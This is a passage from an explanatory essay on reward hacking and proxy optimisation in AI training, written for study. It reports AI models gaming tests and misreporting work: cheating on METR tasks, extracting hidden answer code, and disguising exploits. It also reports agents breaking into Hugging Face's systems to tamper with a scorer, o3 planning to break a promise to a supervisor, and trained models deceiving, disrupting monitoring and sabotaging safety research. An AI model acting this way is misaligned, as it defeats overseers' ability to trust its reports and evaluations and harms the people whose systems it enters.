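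Asking the model shows whether it can state the intention. Whether the signal rewards serving that intention depends on the checking program, not on what the model knows. Here both functions pass the check, so the signal doesn't favour the one the user wants. The model's aim is harder to establish, because it shows only when serving the user and passing the check require different things.

None of these claims implies another. If the program used a thousand hidden lists instead of three, only real sorting functions would pass, and the signal would reward what the user wants. A model trained on that signal could still aim only to pass, and its code would be good until it was tested with a weaker check. A model could also aim at what the user wants even though its training signal favours cheating, at least until training changed it.

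### Why a score-maximiser can ignore what it knows

The reward maximiser that Everitt and colleagues defined covers the lens even when it is certain of the owner's values. If a language model likewise cared only about its score, the user's wishes could affect its choice only by changing the score it predicts. The program with three lists gives the same score whatever the user wants, so her wishes would not affect the model's choice.

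The user's intentions affect the scores once somebody who shares them gives some of those scores. Suppose an honest attempt at the function passes 80 percent of the time, while code that recognises the test lists always passes. A reviewer reads a fraction $q$ of the submissions and gives 0 to any that recognise the lists. This trick now scores $1-q$ on average, so the agent writes honest code once the reviewer reads more than a fifth of the submissions. The agent uses its understanding of the user to predict what the reviewer will object to, and anyone watching would think it was trying to help the user. If the company later cuts the reviews to a tenth of submissions, the trick averages 0.9, above the honest attempt's 0.8, and the agent goes back to it.

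Understanding the intention behind a reward can even make it easier to get the reward without fulfilling the intention. A tax adviser who knows exactly which activity legislators wanted a tax relief to encourage is well placed to design a scheme that lets clients claim the relief without doing any of that activity.

A sufficiently intelligent system would probably realise that its reward was only meant as a stand-in for the intention behind it. But it would use that knowledge, like everything else it knows, to predict scores.

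### Reward need not become the goal

A better reply is that a trained language model may not be this kind of agent at all. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning for such models, the model produces a response $a$ to a situation $s$, a grader gives it a reward $r$, and the training algorithm then changes the model's internal numbers $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

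Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model gives this response, the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction of change that makes the response more likely, and $\alpha$ is a small step size. The reward only sets how far the parameters move. It arrives after the model has responded, and the model normally doesn't receive it as an input. The formula doesn't require the model to predict the reward, want it, or even have a concept of it.

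Natural selection produced a similar gap in people. It favoured ancestors who left many descendants, yet people use contraception and mostly care about things other than how many descendants they have. Selection can also produce things with no aims at all, such as the kitchen knife, which cutlers have improved over centuries.

In 2022 Alex Turner, who wrote about the agent and the blue pixels, coined the usual slogan for this reply, "reward is not the optimisation target". In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) accept his point that a model can consistently earn high reward without reasoning about reward. They call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about the grader guide its actions.

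A policy trained on the three lists could therefore have come to respond to several different things.

| What guides the policy | When only real sorting passes | When recognising the lists also passes | When nobody scores the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user wants | Sorts any list | Sorts any list | Sorts any list |
| What the grader rewards | Sorts any list | Does whatever is likelier to pass | Could do anything |
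| Habits that earned reward before | Sorts any list | Depends on the habits | Depends on the habits |

All three behave alike in the first column, so training confined to that column can't select between them. The cleaning robot's rewards were underdetermined in the same way, though here the uncertainty is about what the policy aims at rather than what the robot's owner wants.

Training can give models odd habits. Højmark and colleagues cite a program that appeared to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took the picture, and a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right when its reward was for collecting a coin. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes a stranger case from OpenAI, where a reward meant to give a chatbot a "Nerdy" personality happened to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models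 trained on this reward learned to mention creatures, OpenAI trained new models on their outputs, and several models ended up fixated on goblins. A habit explains this behaviour just as well as an attempt to please a grader that favoured goblins, and it assumes less.

### Which step of the argument this weakens

The reply refutes only the inference that, because training optimises the measurement, the trained system ranks actions by the measurement. The training algorithm still satisfies premise 3, since it strengthens whatever scored well, regardless of what anyone intended. A program that plans by predicting its own reward, such as Cohen's idealised agent, also satisfies premise 3, and the reply gives no reason to worry less about such programs. The reply does make the aim of a trained policy an open question.

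Training can select for harmful behaviour even if the policy doesn't aim at the score. Suppose the model recognises the lists in 1 percent of its attempts, for no particular reason, and scores 1.0 when it does. Its honest attempts average 0.5. In a simplified picture of training, where each behaviour's share grows in proportion to its average score, the odds that the model recognises the lists double every round, and after ten rounds it does so in about 91 percent of its attempts.

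If the model never tries the trick, however, its share starts at zero and stays there. A model that has learned from human writing that cheating is wrong may not try to cheat, and then there is no cheating for training to reward. That protection would come from the writing, which is outside the measurement, so the argument's conclusion that somebody has to add something to the measurement still holds.

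The reply is also discouraging. If reward doesn't automatically become the goal, then a perfect reward doesn't either, so a designer who managed to write down exactly what she wanted could still get a policy that aims at something else.

### Models that exploit their tests

In June 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined whether instructions could stop a model from exploiting a task's scoring. Rogero reprints the results.

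| Addition to the task prompt | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will support Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The prompt included the user's intention, at least in outline, yet the exploits continued. A lack of information about whether the user would welcome shortcuts therefore explains them poorly. The reprinted table omits the number of attempts, so the differences between 70, 80 and 95 percent may mean little. High rates have also appeared since then. Rogero cites a later METR report in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80 percent of its attempts at tasks from an early version of a coding benchmark.

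These rates do not show that the models recognised what they were doing as cheating. Before answering, many current models write out their reasoning in what is called a chain of thought. Rogero also reports a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72 percent of reward-hacking episodes contained an explicit justification in the chain of thought. Thaman takes this to suggest that models often present exploits as legitimate ways to solve the problem. A model can know in general that users dislike cheating and still misjudge, or talk itself into misjudging, whether a particular method counts as cheating.

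METR (2026) found the same behaviour while trying to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

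| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The first and last estimates come from the same attempts by the same model, and they differ by a factor of more than 20 only because the definition of success changed. A developer who looked at the raw score would get a very favourable impression of what the model could do for a user. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

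The evaluation provides less evidence about motive, because METR tested what the model could do rather than what it aimed at. METR also believes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. It did note some clearly undesirable tendencies in the model, including cheating and concealing misbehaviour, based on its own observations and on incidents that OpenAI shared with it.

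In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on six days they spent at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents' most common stated reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Some agents were looking for solutions to their tasks instead. The agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

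The agents also wrongly thought the scorer would fail anyone who had obviously cheated, so they put a lot of work into making their cheating look legitimate. A simple habit of repeating what had earned reward doesn't explain this very well, because they were responding to a rule they had inferred, which did not exist. A belief about the scorer seems to explain it better. But the evidence for their reasons comes from their chains of thought, and a model's written reasons may not be what caused its behaviour.

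### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

An experiment can test for such guidance directly by changing what a model believes about its grader and observing whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research changed these beliefs by training models on invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, that describe what a grader prefers. They avoided putting the preference in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise that it was being tested.

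If the documents described only the grader, the results would be ambiguous. A model that learns that graders reward a certain style of code might conclude that users like the style too, and adopt it to help them. The researchers therefore gave the grader and somebody else, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, opposite preferences. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$ and the other party $D$ prefers its opposite, and another copy with the preferences swapped. If $R$ is how often the feature appears in a copy's work, the measure is

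$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

A model that follows the grader gets a positive number, and one that follows the other party gets a negative number.

The most telling use of this method concerned honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then faced a coding task it could finish only with that tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The researchers tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, both saved during a capabilities training run that included no safety training.

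| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that served its developer would have shown the reverse pattern. The late version followed the grader in both conditions and often made this choice explicit in its chain of thought. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a striking example, the model could state the intention but acted on the score. It planned to make the promise and then break it, and wrote, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor."

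The late version had broken its promise at close to the same rate before reading any of the invented documents, so the documents did not create the dishonesty. The belief that the grader rewards honesty lowered the rate. The pattern also appeared in a second test, where the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

Højmark and colleagues tested whether the effect went beyond honesty by using coding style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Across four model versions from the same training run, the influence of the grader's preferences grew, while results for conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. The growth was clear in two of the four main coding tests and mixed in the other two.

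They also compared two models before and after Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained them in a way that taught them to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so learning to cheat seems to have made them more responsive to graders in general. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) similarly propose in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that training on shortcuts can teach a model to treat the evaluator as something separate from the task.

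To check how far these numbers can be trusted, the researchers trained one copy of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, another to please the user and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but it failed for the copy meant to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. The researchers blame that copy's training, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader. They also had to adjust their documents a good deal before the method worked, so a result of zero on a new model would be hard to interpret.

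With those reservations, this is the best evidence that a policy can come to aim at the score, and that more training on rewards can strengthen the aim. Turner is right that this need not happen, but it did happen to a considerable degree in one training run on fairly short tasks. The versions of o3 had no safety training, and the experiment does not show how a released model would behave.

### Permitting the exploit during training

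If the same reward can produce different aims, a designer might be able to influence which one develops without changing the reward. In inoculation prompting, designers try to do this by changing the instructions. They keep the flawed reward, but during training they ask the model for the behaviour that the reward wrongly favours, and they leave out that request when people later use the model.

During training, the cleaning robot's owner would tell it, "Today only the photograph matters." If the robot then hides the dirt under the rug and gets a high score, it has done what she asked, and the score may strengthen obedience to her requests. Without that instruction, the same score would strengthen hiding dirt from someone who wanted a clean room.

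Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues tested the idea in four settings in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). In the one closest to the sorting example, they trained a small language model on coding answers that all passed one visible test by returning a fixed value. They added an instruction to each training prompt, for example that the code should work only on the provided test and fail on everything else. They then gave the model new problems without the instruction and checked its code on two hidden tests.

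The model wrote more correct solutions and cheated less than one trained on the same answers with ordinary prompts. With two of the four instructions that Wichers and colleagues tried, it did better than before the training, although every training answer was a cheat. They think that it still learned proper code and how to follow instructions from those answers. Unrelated instructions, such as not to write in the programming language C#, worked much worse, so the benefit did not come merely from changing the prompt between training and testing.

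In another setting, the model was trained on restaurant reviews selected so that those mentioning ambience always had high ratings. Telling the model about this pattern during training kept it from relying on the pattern later, and the best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the skewed data. Most of the suitable instructions also helped in the other two settings, which involved agreeing with users' mathematical mistakes and writing abusive replies on Reddit.

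One possible explanation is that an instruction to cheat leaves the model little to learn from a cheating answer. This kind of training changes the model to make each training answer $y$ more probable, with more pressure to change the less probable the answer already is. The usual measure of that pressure is $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives the answer after prompt $x$. If a cheating answer has a probability of 0.01 under an ordinary prompt, the value is about 4.6. If an instruction to cheat raises the probability to 0.9, the value falls to about 0.1.

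The explanation predicts that instructions that make an untrained model cheat more will protect it better, and they generally did. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in the four cases where Wichers and colleagues could calculate one. But in the coding experiment just described, none of the instructions had made the model cheat before training, and they still protected it. So the explanation is at best incomplete, and Rogero says the reasons for the technique's success are poorly understood.

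The technique can depend on small differences in wording. In the mathematics setting, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked well, but telling it to "respond" that way worked much worse. The designers also have to know about the unwanted behaviour in advance, and early experiments suggested that the protection may weaken as training goes on. Inoculation also made two of the six models more likely to misbehave when asked to.

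This willingness suggests that the model has learned the behaviour and tied it to a request. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, who developed the method independently and also titled their paper *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found good evidence for this. They inoculated models against the effects of training on insecure code, which can make a model malicious well outside programming. Their models seemed fine by default, but a prompt telling them that they were evil easily brought the malice back. Even the prompt "You write insecure code" did so to some degree. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues report in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that common interventions can hide this kind of misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it.

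Wichers and colleagues trained their models on finished examples rather than rewards, so their experiments are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. The closest thing to a replication with rewards comes from Anthropic. According to Rogero, its researchers found that models which learned to reward hack also became far more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. Telling the models during training that reward hacking was acceptable worked better, though the researchers recommend it only as one protection among several.

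If that result holds up, it supports Turner's side of the argument. The grader still rewarded the exploits, but the models generalised differently from them because the instructions had changed what the exploits meant. However, the useful information came from people who knew the grader was flawed and said so in the prompt, not from the reward.

### Why the model wants a high score

Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it treats the grader's approval as an end in itself or pursues approval to protect some further goal, for example by giving its developers no reason to retrain it. Both kinds of model would have followed the grader in the experiment with the promise. They would behave differently once the grader could no longer affect anything the model cared about, but the experiment did not include such a situation.

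A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably reveal which kind it is, or whether it is thinking about a grader at all. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor its reasoning mentioned grading. In another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. This result doesn't show which kind of model it is, because a model that pursues reward for its own sake and one that pursues it as a means to something else would both need such a representation.

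Models can also recognise tests of this kind. One model studied by Højmark and colleagues reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward it for doing so, and it gave the same answer that a model devoted to users would have given.

The same difficulty leads METR to find it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, since this suggests that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. If future models misbehave much less, METR could become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. It adds that testing a model before release cannot rule this out, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

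## When optimising the measurement harms the intention

A gap between the measurement and the intention does no harm until the system takes an action on which the two differ. The camera would have given a covered lens a perfect score from the day the owner installed it, but this did her no harm as long as the robot left the lens uncovered. The harm therefore depends on premise 4, that stronger optimisation finds such actions.

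In the original table, as the robot's search widened from two actions to four, the score of the action it chose rose from 0.9 to 0.95 to 1.0, while that action's intended value fell from 0.9 to 0.2 to 0. The chosen action's score can't fall as the search widens, because the earlier actions are still available, but its intended value can.

The owner could respond by looking for a measurement that no amount of searching can turn against her, or by limiting the search.

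### A proxy that never misleads

Skalse and colleagues proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that an unhackable proxy is almost never available. Two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If they are unhackable, raising one can never lower the other. The theorem covers any set of policies that includes at least one policy together with every policy whose action probabilities differ from it only slightly. On such a set, two unhackable reward functions must rank all the policies identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same value. Apart from that exception, a proxy is safe only if it already contains the owner's whole ranking.

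Suppose the owner keeps her camera but has an inspector score the robot instead. He gives 1 for cleaning the room and 0 for anything else. He never ranks two of the four actions the wrong way round, although he treats the three worse ones as equal. But a robot that chooses at random, cleaning on a tenth of days and covering the lens on the rest, averages 0.1 from the inspector and 0.09 in intended value. One that hides the dirt every day gets 0 from the inspector and 0.2 in intended value. The first robot therefore scores higher, although the owner would prefer the second.

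The proof for policies that can change over time uses the same trick. If two reward functions are unhackable and neither is constant, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. A robot can follow the best one with probability $\lambda$ and the worst one otherwise. Any other policy has the same value as one of these mixtures, with $\lambda = \alpha$ under the first reward function and $\lambda = \beta$ under the second. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differed, the mixture halfway between them would score higher than the policy under one function and lower under the other, which unhackability rules out. So $\alpha = \beta$ for every policy, and both functions rank the policies in the same order.

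Limiting the robot to policies that already score close to the maximum doesn't help, because that set still has volume. But Skalse and colleagues proved that a finite set of policies, such as all those that never choose at random, always has an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small error in this result, which holds only if the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. A policy's visit counts record how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less.

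A robot that can only clean or leave the dirt shows why the correction is necessary. Two points always lie on a line, and a score must put cleaning first, put leaving the dirt first, or tie them. Putting cleaning first agrees completely with the owner, putting leaving the dirt first reverses her ranking, and a tie gives the robot no guidance. With all four actions and no random choices, the inspector's score is a safe proxy of the kind the theorem guarantees.

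Whether a proxy reward is safe can depend on exactly how much a person values each outcome. Rewarding a robot equally for each room it cleans is safe if the owner of the house values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 2. If she values a clean kitchen at 3, the same reward is hackable, because the robot earns more for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, worth 2.5 to her together, than for cleaning only the kitchen.

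### Whether the optimiser finds the exploit

The inspector's scores are hackable once the robot can choose at random, yet a robot that maximises them cleans every day. Skalse and colleagues say their definition of hackability is arguably too strict, because it counts policies that would be very good for the owner but score badly, even when an optimiser is unlikely to find them. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

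*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes the behaviour a method of optimisation could produce from the behaviour a particular optimiser finds. One method it compares is best-of-$n$, which draws $n$ candidates from an existing policy and keeps the highest-scoring one.

Suppose that, before any training, the robot leaves the dirt 49 percent of the time, cleans it 50 percent, hides it 0.9 percent and covers the lens 0.1 percent. If it draws several plans at these rates and carries out the one with the highest camera score, the averages are as follows.

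| Plans drawn | Camera score | Intended value | Chance of choosing the rug or the lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.44 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.07 | almost 100% |

Ten draws help the owner a great deal because they almost always include a plan to clean, but a thousand draws almost always include one of the tricks as well. If the tricks were rarer, the robot could draw more plans before doing any harm. So the damage depends on how common the exploits are compared with good behaviour, and on how much the optimiser searches.

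Not every inaccurate proxy produces this pattern. As Wahi points out, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant gives the wrong value for every action, but no amount of searching makes it harmful.

### Leaving something out

A university department that wants good research might count publications. At first this probably helps, but its members have limited time, and the count doesn't measure originality or significance. Eventually they raise the count by publishing several versions of the same paper, and their research becomes less original and significant.

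Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modelled this kind of failure in 2020. Neth's 2026 paper *Against Proxy Optimization* restates their model and criticises the conclusion they drew from it. In the model, a state of the world is a list of numbers called features, such as the amounts of happiness and beauty. True utility rises with every feature, while the proxy depends on only some of them. Every feature uses resources, which are limited, and has a lowest possible value.

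Under these conditions, maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its minimum. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on a feature the proxy measures, and get a higher score. The theorem holds even if people don't value the measured feature. If the proxy is the number a camera records, cleanliness is an omitted feature, and it falls to its minimum as long as raising the number competes with cleaning for the same effort.

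This still doesn't prove that people end up worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell added a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for any level of utility, the feasible states with at least that much utility form a closed and bounded set. The condition holds exactly when optimising any proxy would eventually reduce true utility to any level, however low, provided that some omitted feature can fall far enough.

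Neth's objection concerns that last proviso. Suppose that true utility is $x + y$, the proxy is $x$, neither feature can be negative, and the affordable states satisfy

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20.$$

True utility is highest, at about 6.64, when $x$ and $y$ are both about 3.32. Maximising the proxy leads to $y = 0$ and $x = \log_2 19$, or about 4.25. An optimiser that starts at (3, 3) could reach this point by first using up its spare resources and then cutting $y$.

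| $x$ (the proxy) | $y$ | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The last step lowers $y$ by 1 to raise $x$ by 0.08. An optimiser that starts at (2, 2) ends at the same point, but true utility rises from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, and in the second, optimising the proxy leaves people slightly better off because $y$ cannot fall any further.

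Neth also thinks that Compactness is too demanding, since it excludes any utility function with a lower limit. Proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. He replaces it with two conditions:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every affordable state with the highest possible true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then never gives the best result.
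- **Actual Balance:** some omitted feature is above its minimum at the start, and every affordable state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the start. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

The example satisfies Minimal Balance from either starting point, but Actual Balance only from (3, 3). Actual Balance seems plausible for a world that is already going fairly well in ways nobody measures, but a person in a desperate situation might reasonably accept a crude proxy.

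Measuring $y$ and maximising true utility would gain about 2.4 over maximising the proxy, so it is worth doing if the measurement itself reduces utility by less than that. All these results describe the outcome of running optimisation to completion, and Neth stresses that they don't show how quickly the harm arrives.

### Why the true reward rises and then falls

In the table of $x$ and $y$, true utility rose until the resources ran out, then fell. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains the law geometrically for trained agents.

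Each policy can be represented by its visit counts, which make it a point in a space with many dimensions. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's value depends on how far its point lies in that direction.

Training on the proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction. The true reward rises as well, as long as its direction is less than 90 degrees from the proxy's. Eventually the path hits one of the faces and turns to follow that face in whichever direction still raises the proxy. It turns again at the next face. Each turn takes the path further from the proxy's direction, and after one of them the true reward may start to fall.

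Karwowski and colleagues looked for this effect in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments. They created proxies by blending a true reward function with a second, random one. In 19.3 percent of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased. This happened less often when the proxy was close to the true reward. Human designers don't choose proxies at random, so the percentage can't be used to estimate how often real ones fail.

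The geometry also provides a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designer is confident that the proxy's direction is within an angle $\theta$ of the true reward's. A training step that is itself at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy could be as much as $\varphi + \theta$ away from the true reward. The step is sure to help only if this sum is below 90 degrees, which is the same as $\cos\varphi > \sin\theta$. Since $\cos\varphi$ determines how fast the proxy rises, the designer can check this without seeing the true reward. Training stops when

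$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1}) - J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin\theta \, \lVert R_1 \rVert,$$

where $J_1$ is the value under the proxy, $\eta_i$ is the list of visit counts of policy $\pi_i$, and $\lVert R_1 \rVert$ is the fastest rate at which the proxy can rise. If $\theta$ is 30 degrees, training stops once the proxy rises at less than half that rate.

In the cleaning robot's original table, the angle between the two columns is about 76 degrees. If the robot starts by choosing among the four actions with equal probability, its average intended value is 0.3. Training first removes the habit of leaving the dirt, which raises the value to about 0.35. The path then hits a face, and the rule stops training. Further training would shift probability from cleaning to covering the lens, and the value would fall to 0. The rule prevents that fall, but it leaves the robot far short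 of the 0.9 it could get by cleaning.

In the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it also lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle $\theta$ might fall, even though most of them would still be rising. If the real angle is larger than $\theta$, the result can be as bad as with no rule. Calculating the robot's 76 degrees requires the column of intended values. A designer without that column has to estimate the angle another way, such as by paying experts to judge a sample of the robot's behaviour.

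Neth considers a looser rule of optimising the best available proxy, stopping when things start getting worse, and looking for a better proxy. This rule doesn't require knowing the angle, but somebody has to tell whether true utility is rising or falling. That is difficult if the harm arrives late or if other events are also making things worse.

The true reward can also fall without warning. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which it rose along with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives a reason to expect this when an adversary is exploiting the proxy, since the adversary benefits from waiting until testing is over. In such cases, good results under weak optimisation are poor evidence that strong optimisation will also go well.

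### Measured curves

In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton published the best-known measurements of over-optimisation in language models. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained proxy reward models on its labels, and optimised a language model against the proxies. They then used the gold model to score the language model's outputs.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far a policy $\pi$ has moved from its starting policy $\pi_0$:

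$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The divergence is 0 when the two policies are identical, and large when $\pi$ often gives responses that were very rare before optimisation. For best-of-$n$ it is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.4 for ten draws and 5.9 for a thousand. The gold reward at first rose roughly with the square root of the divergence, then levelled off or fell beyond some point. The robot that draws plans from its old habits produces a curve of the same general shape.

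Later work confirms that the problem is widespread, but also that true reward does not always follow the same curve. Wang and colleagues report over-optimisation in ordinary RLHF, in methods that train directly on people's comparisons, and in methods that select among finished answers without changing the model. Wahi cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which, as optimisation increases, true reward may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then recover.

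In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, the proxy rewarded surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward hardly moved. The model used more and more of these features until its answers reached the length limit. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. There was no early period of real improvement that stopping sooner could have preserved.

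Wahi describes a similar case in which an automatic process rewrote a system's instructions to increase a judge's approval rate, without training the model itself. One revision copied vocabulary the judge favoured. The share of answers whose reasoning the judge approved rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the system's precision at identifying defects, which was its job, did not change.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. People make $M$ comparisons between responses, and a fraction $p$ of all responses are relevant to any given prompt. If the policy's divergence from its starting point is at most $K$, the gain in true reward is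 at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy cannot raise this ceiling. More data raises it, but slowly. If $p$ is 0.01, going from 100,000 comparisons to 10 million raises the ceiling by about 27 percent. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting $K$ grow no faster than $\log(pM)$.

They tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the results. But in both the theory and the experiments, they assume that the comparisons come from the true reward, perhaps with some random noise, so the proxy's errors come from having too few comparisons. More data would not reduce the camera's error in the same way.

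### Staying close to a reference policy

Companies that use RLHF usually include a penalty for moving away from the original model. If $U$ is the proxy reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Developers hope that the proxy is reasonably accurate for the behaviour the original model produces. For a single choice among actions, the best policy multiplies each action's original probability by $e^{U/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

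With the robot's original habits of leaving, cleaning, hiding and covering as the reference policy, $\beta = 1$ gives an average intended value of 0.65, up from 0.50 with no training. A weaker penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ raises it to 0.87, but $\beta = 0.01$ drops it to 0.03, because the robot now covers the lens 92 percent of the time. The penalty works very well at the right strength, but the camera scores can't be used to find that strength, because they keep rising as the penalty weakens, from 0.66 to 0.90 to 0.995.

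Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether the penalty works can also depend on how the proxy's errors are distributed. They write the proxy as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true utility and $X$ is the error. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. When the error is heavy-tailed, some policies have an enormous average proxy reward even though they barely differ from the original policy and are no more useful.

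For example, suppose that under the original policy the probability of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^2$. A new policy can raise the average reward by at least 10 if it gets rewards above $t$ with probability $10/t$ and otherwise behaves as before. For $t$ = 1,000, this changes about one response in a hundred, and the divergence is about 0.08. For $t$ = 1,000,000, it changes about one response in a hundred thousand, and the divergence is about 0.00015. The penalty almost disappears, and so does any effect on true utility, since nearly all responses are the same as before. If the probability of a reward above $t$ were $e^{-t}$ instead, the same increase would require a divergence of about 10 for both values of $t$.

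If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise average true utility without limit. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text that one model would overrate. A policy that used the best string 1 percent of the time would have gained less than 0.03 in average reward, despite a divergence of more than 13.

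They caution that independence probably fails in practice and that future rewards may have heavier tails. On the other hand, a policy that exploits a heavy tail is only one of many with a high score, and training may not find it. Capping the reward removes the heavy tail. But a cap wouldn't help the cleaning robot's owner, because her camera's scores already stop at 1, and the robot still covers the lens when the penalty is weak.

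### Choosing at random among the good actions

A quantiliser picks an action at random from the top-scoring fraction $q$ of a base distribution $P$ that the designer trusts, rather than looking for the best action. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines it so that an action above the cut-off has probability $P(a)/q$, an action below it has probability 0, and actions exactly at the cut-off share the remainder in proportion to $P$. No action is therefore more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under $P$. If actions drawn from $P$ cause 1 unit of harm on average, a quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ causes at most 10 units on average.

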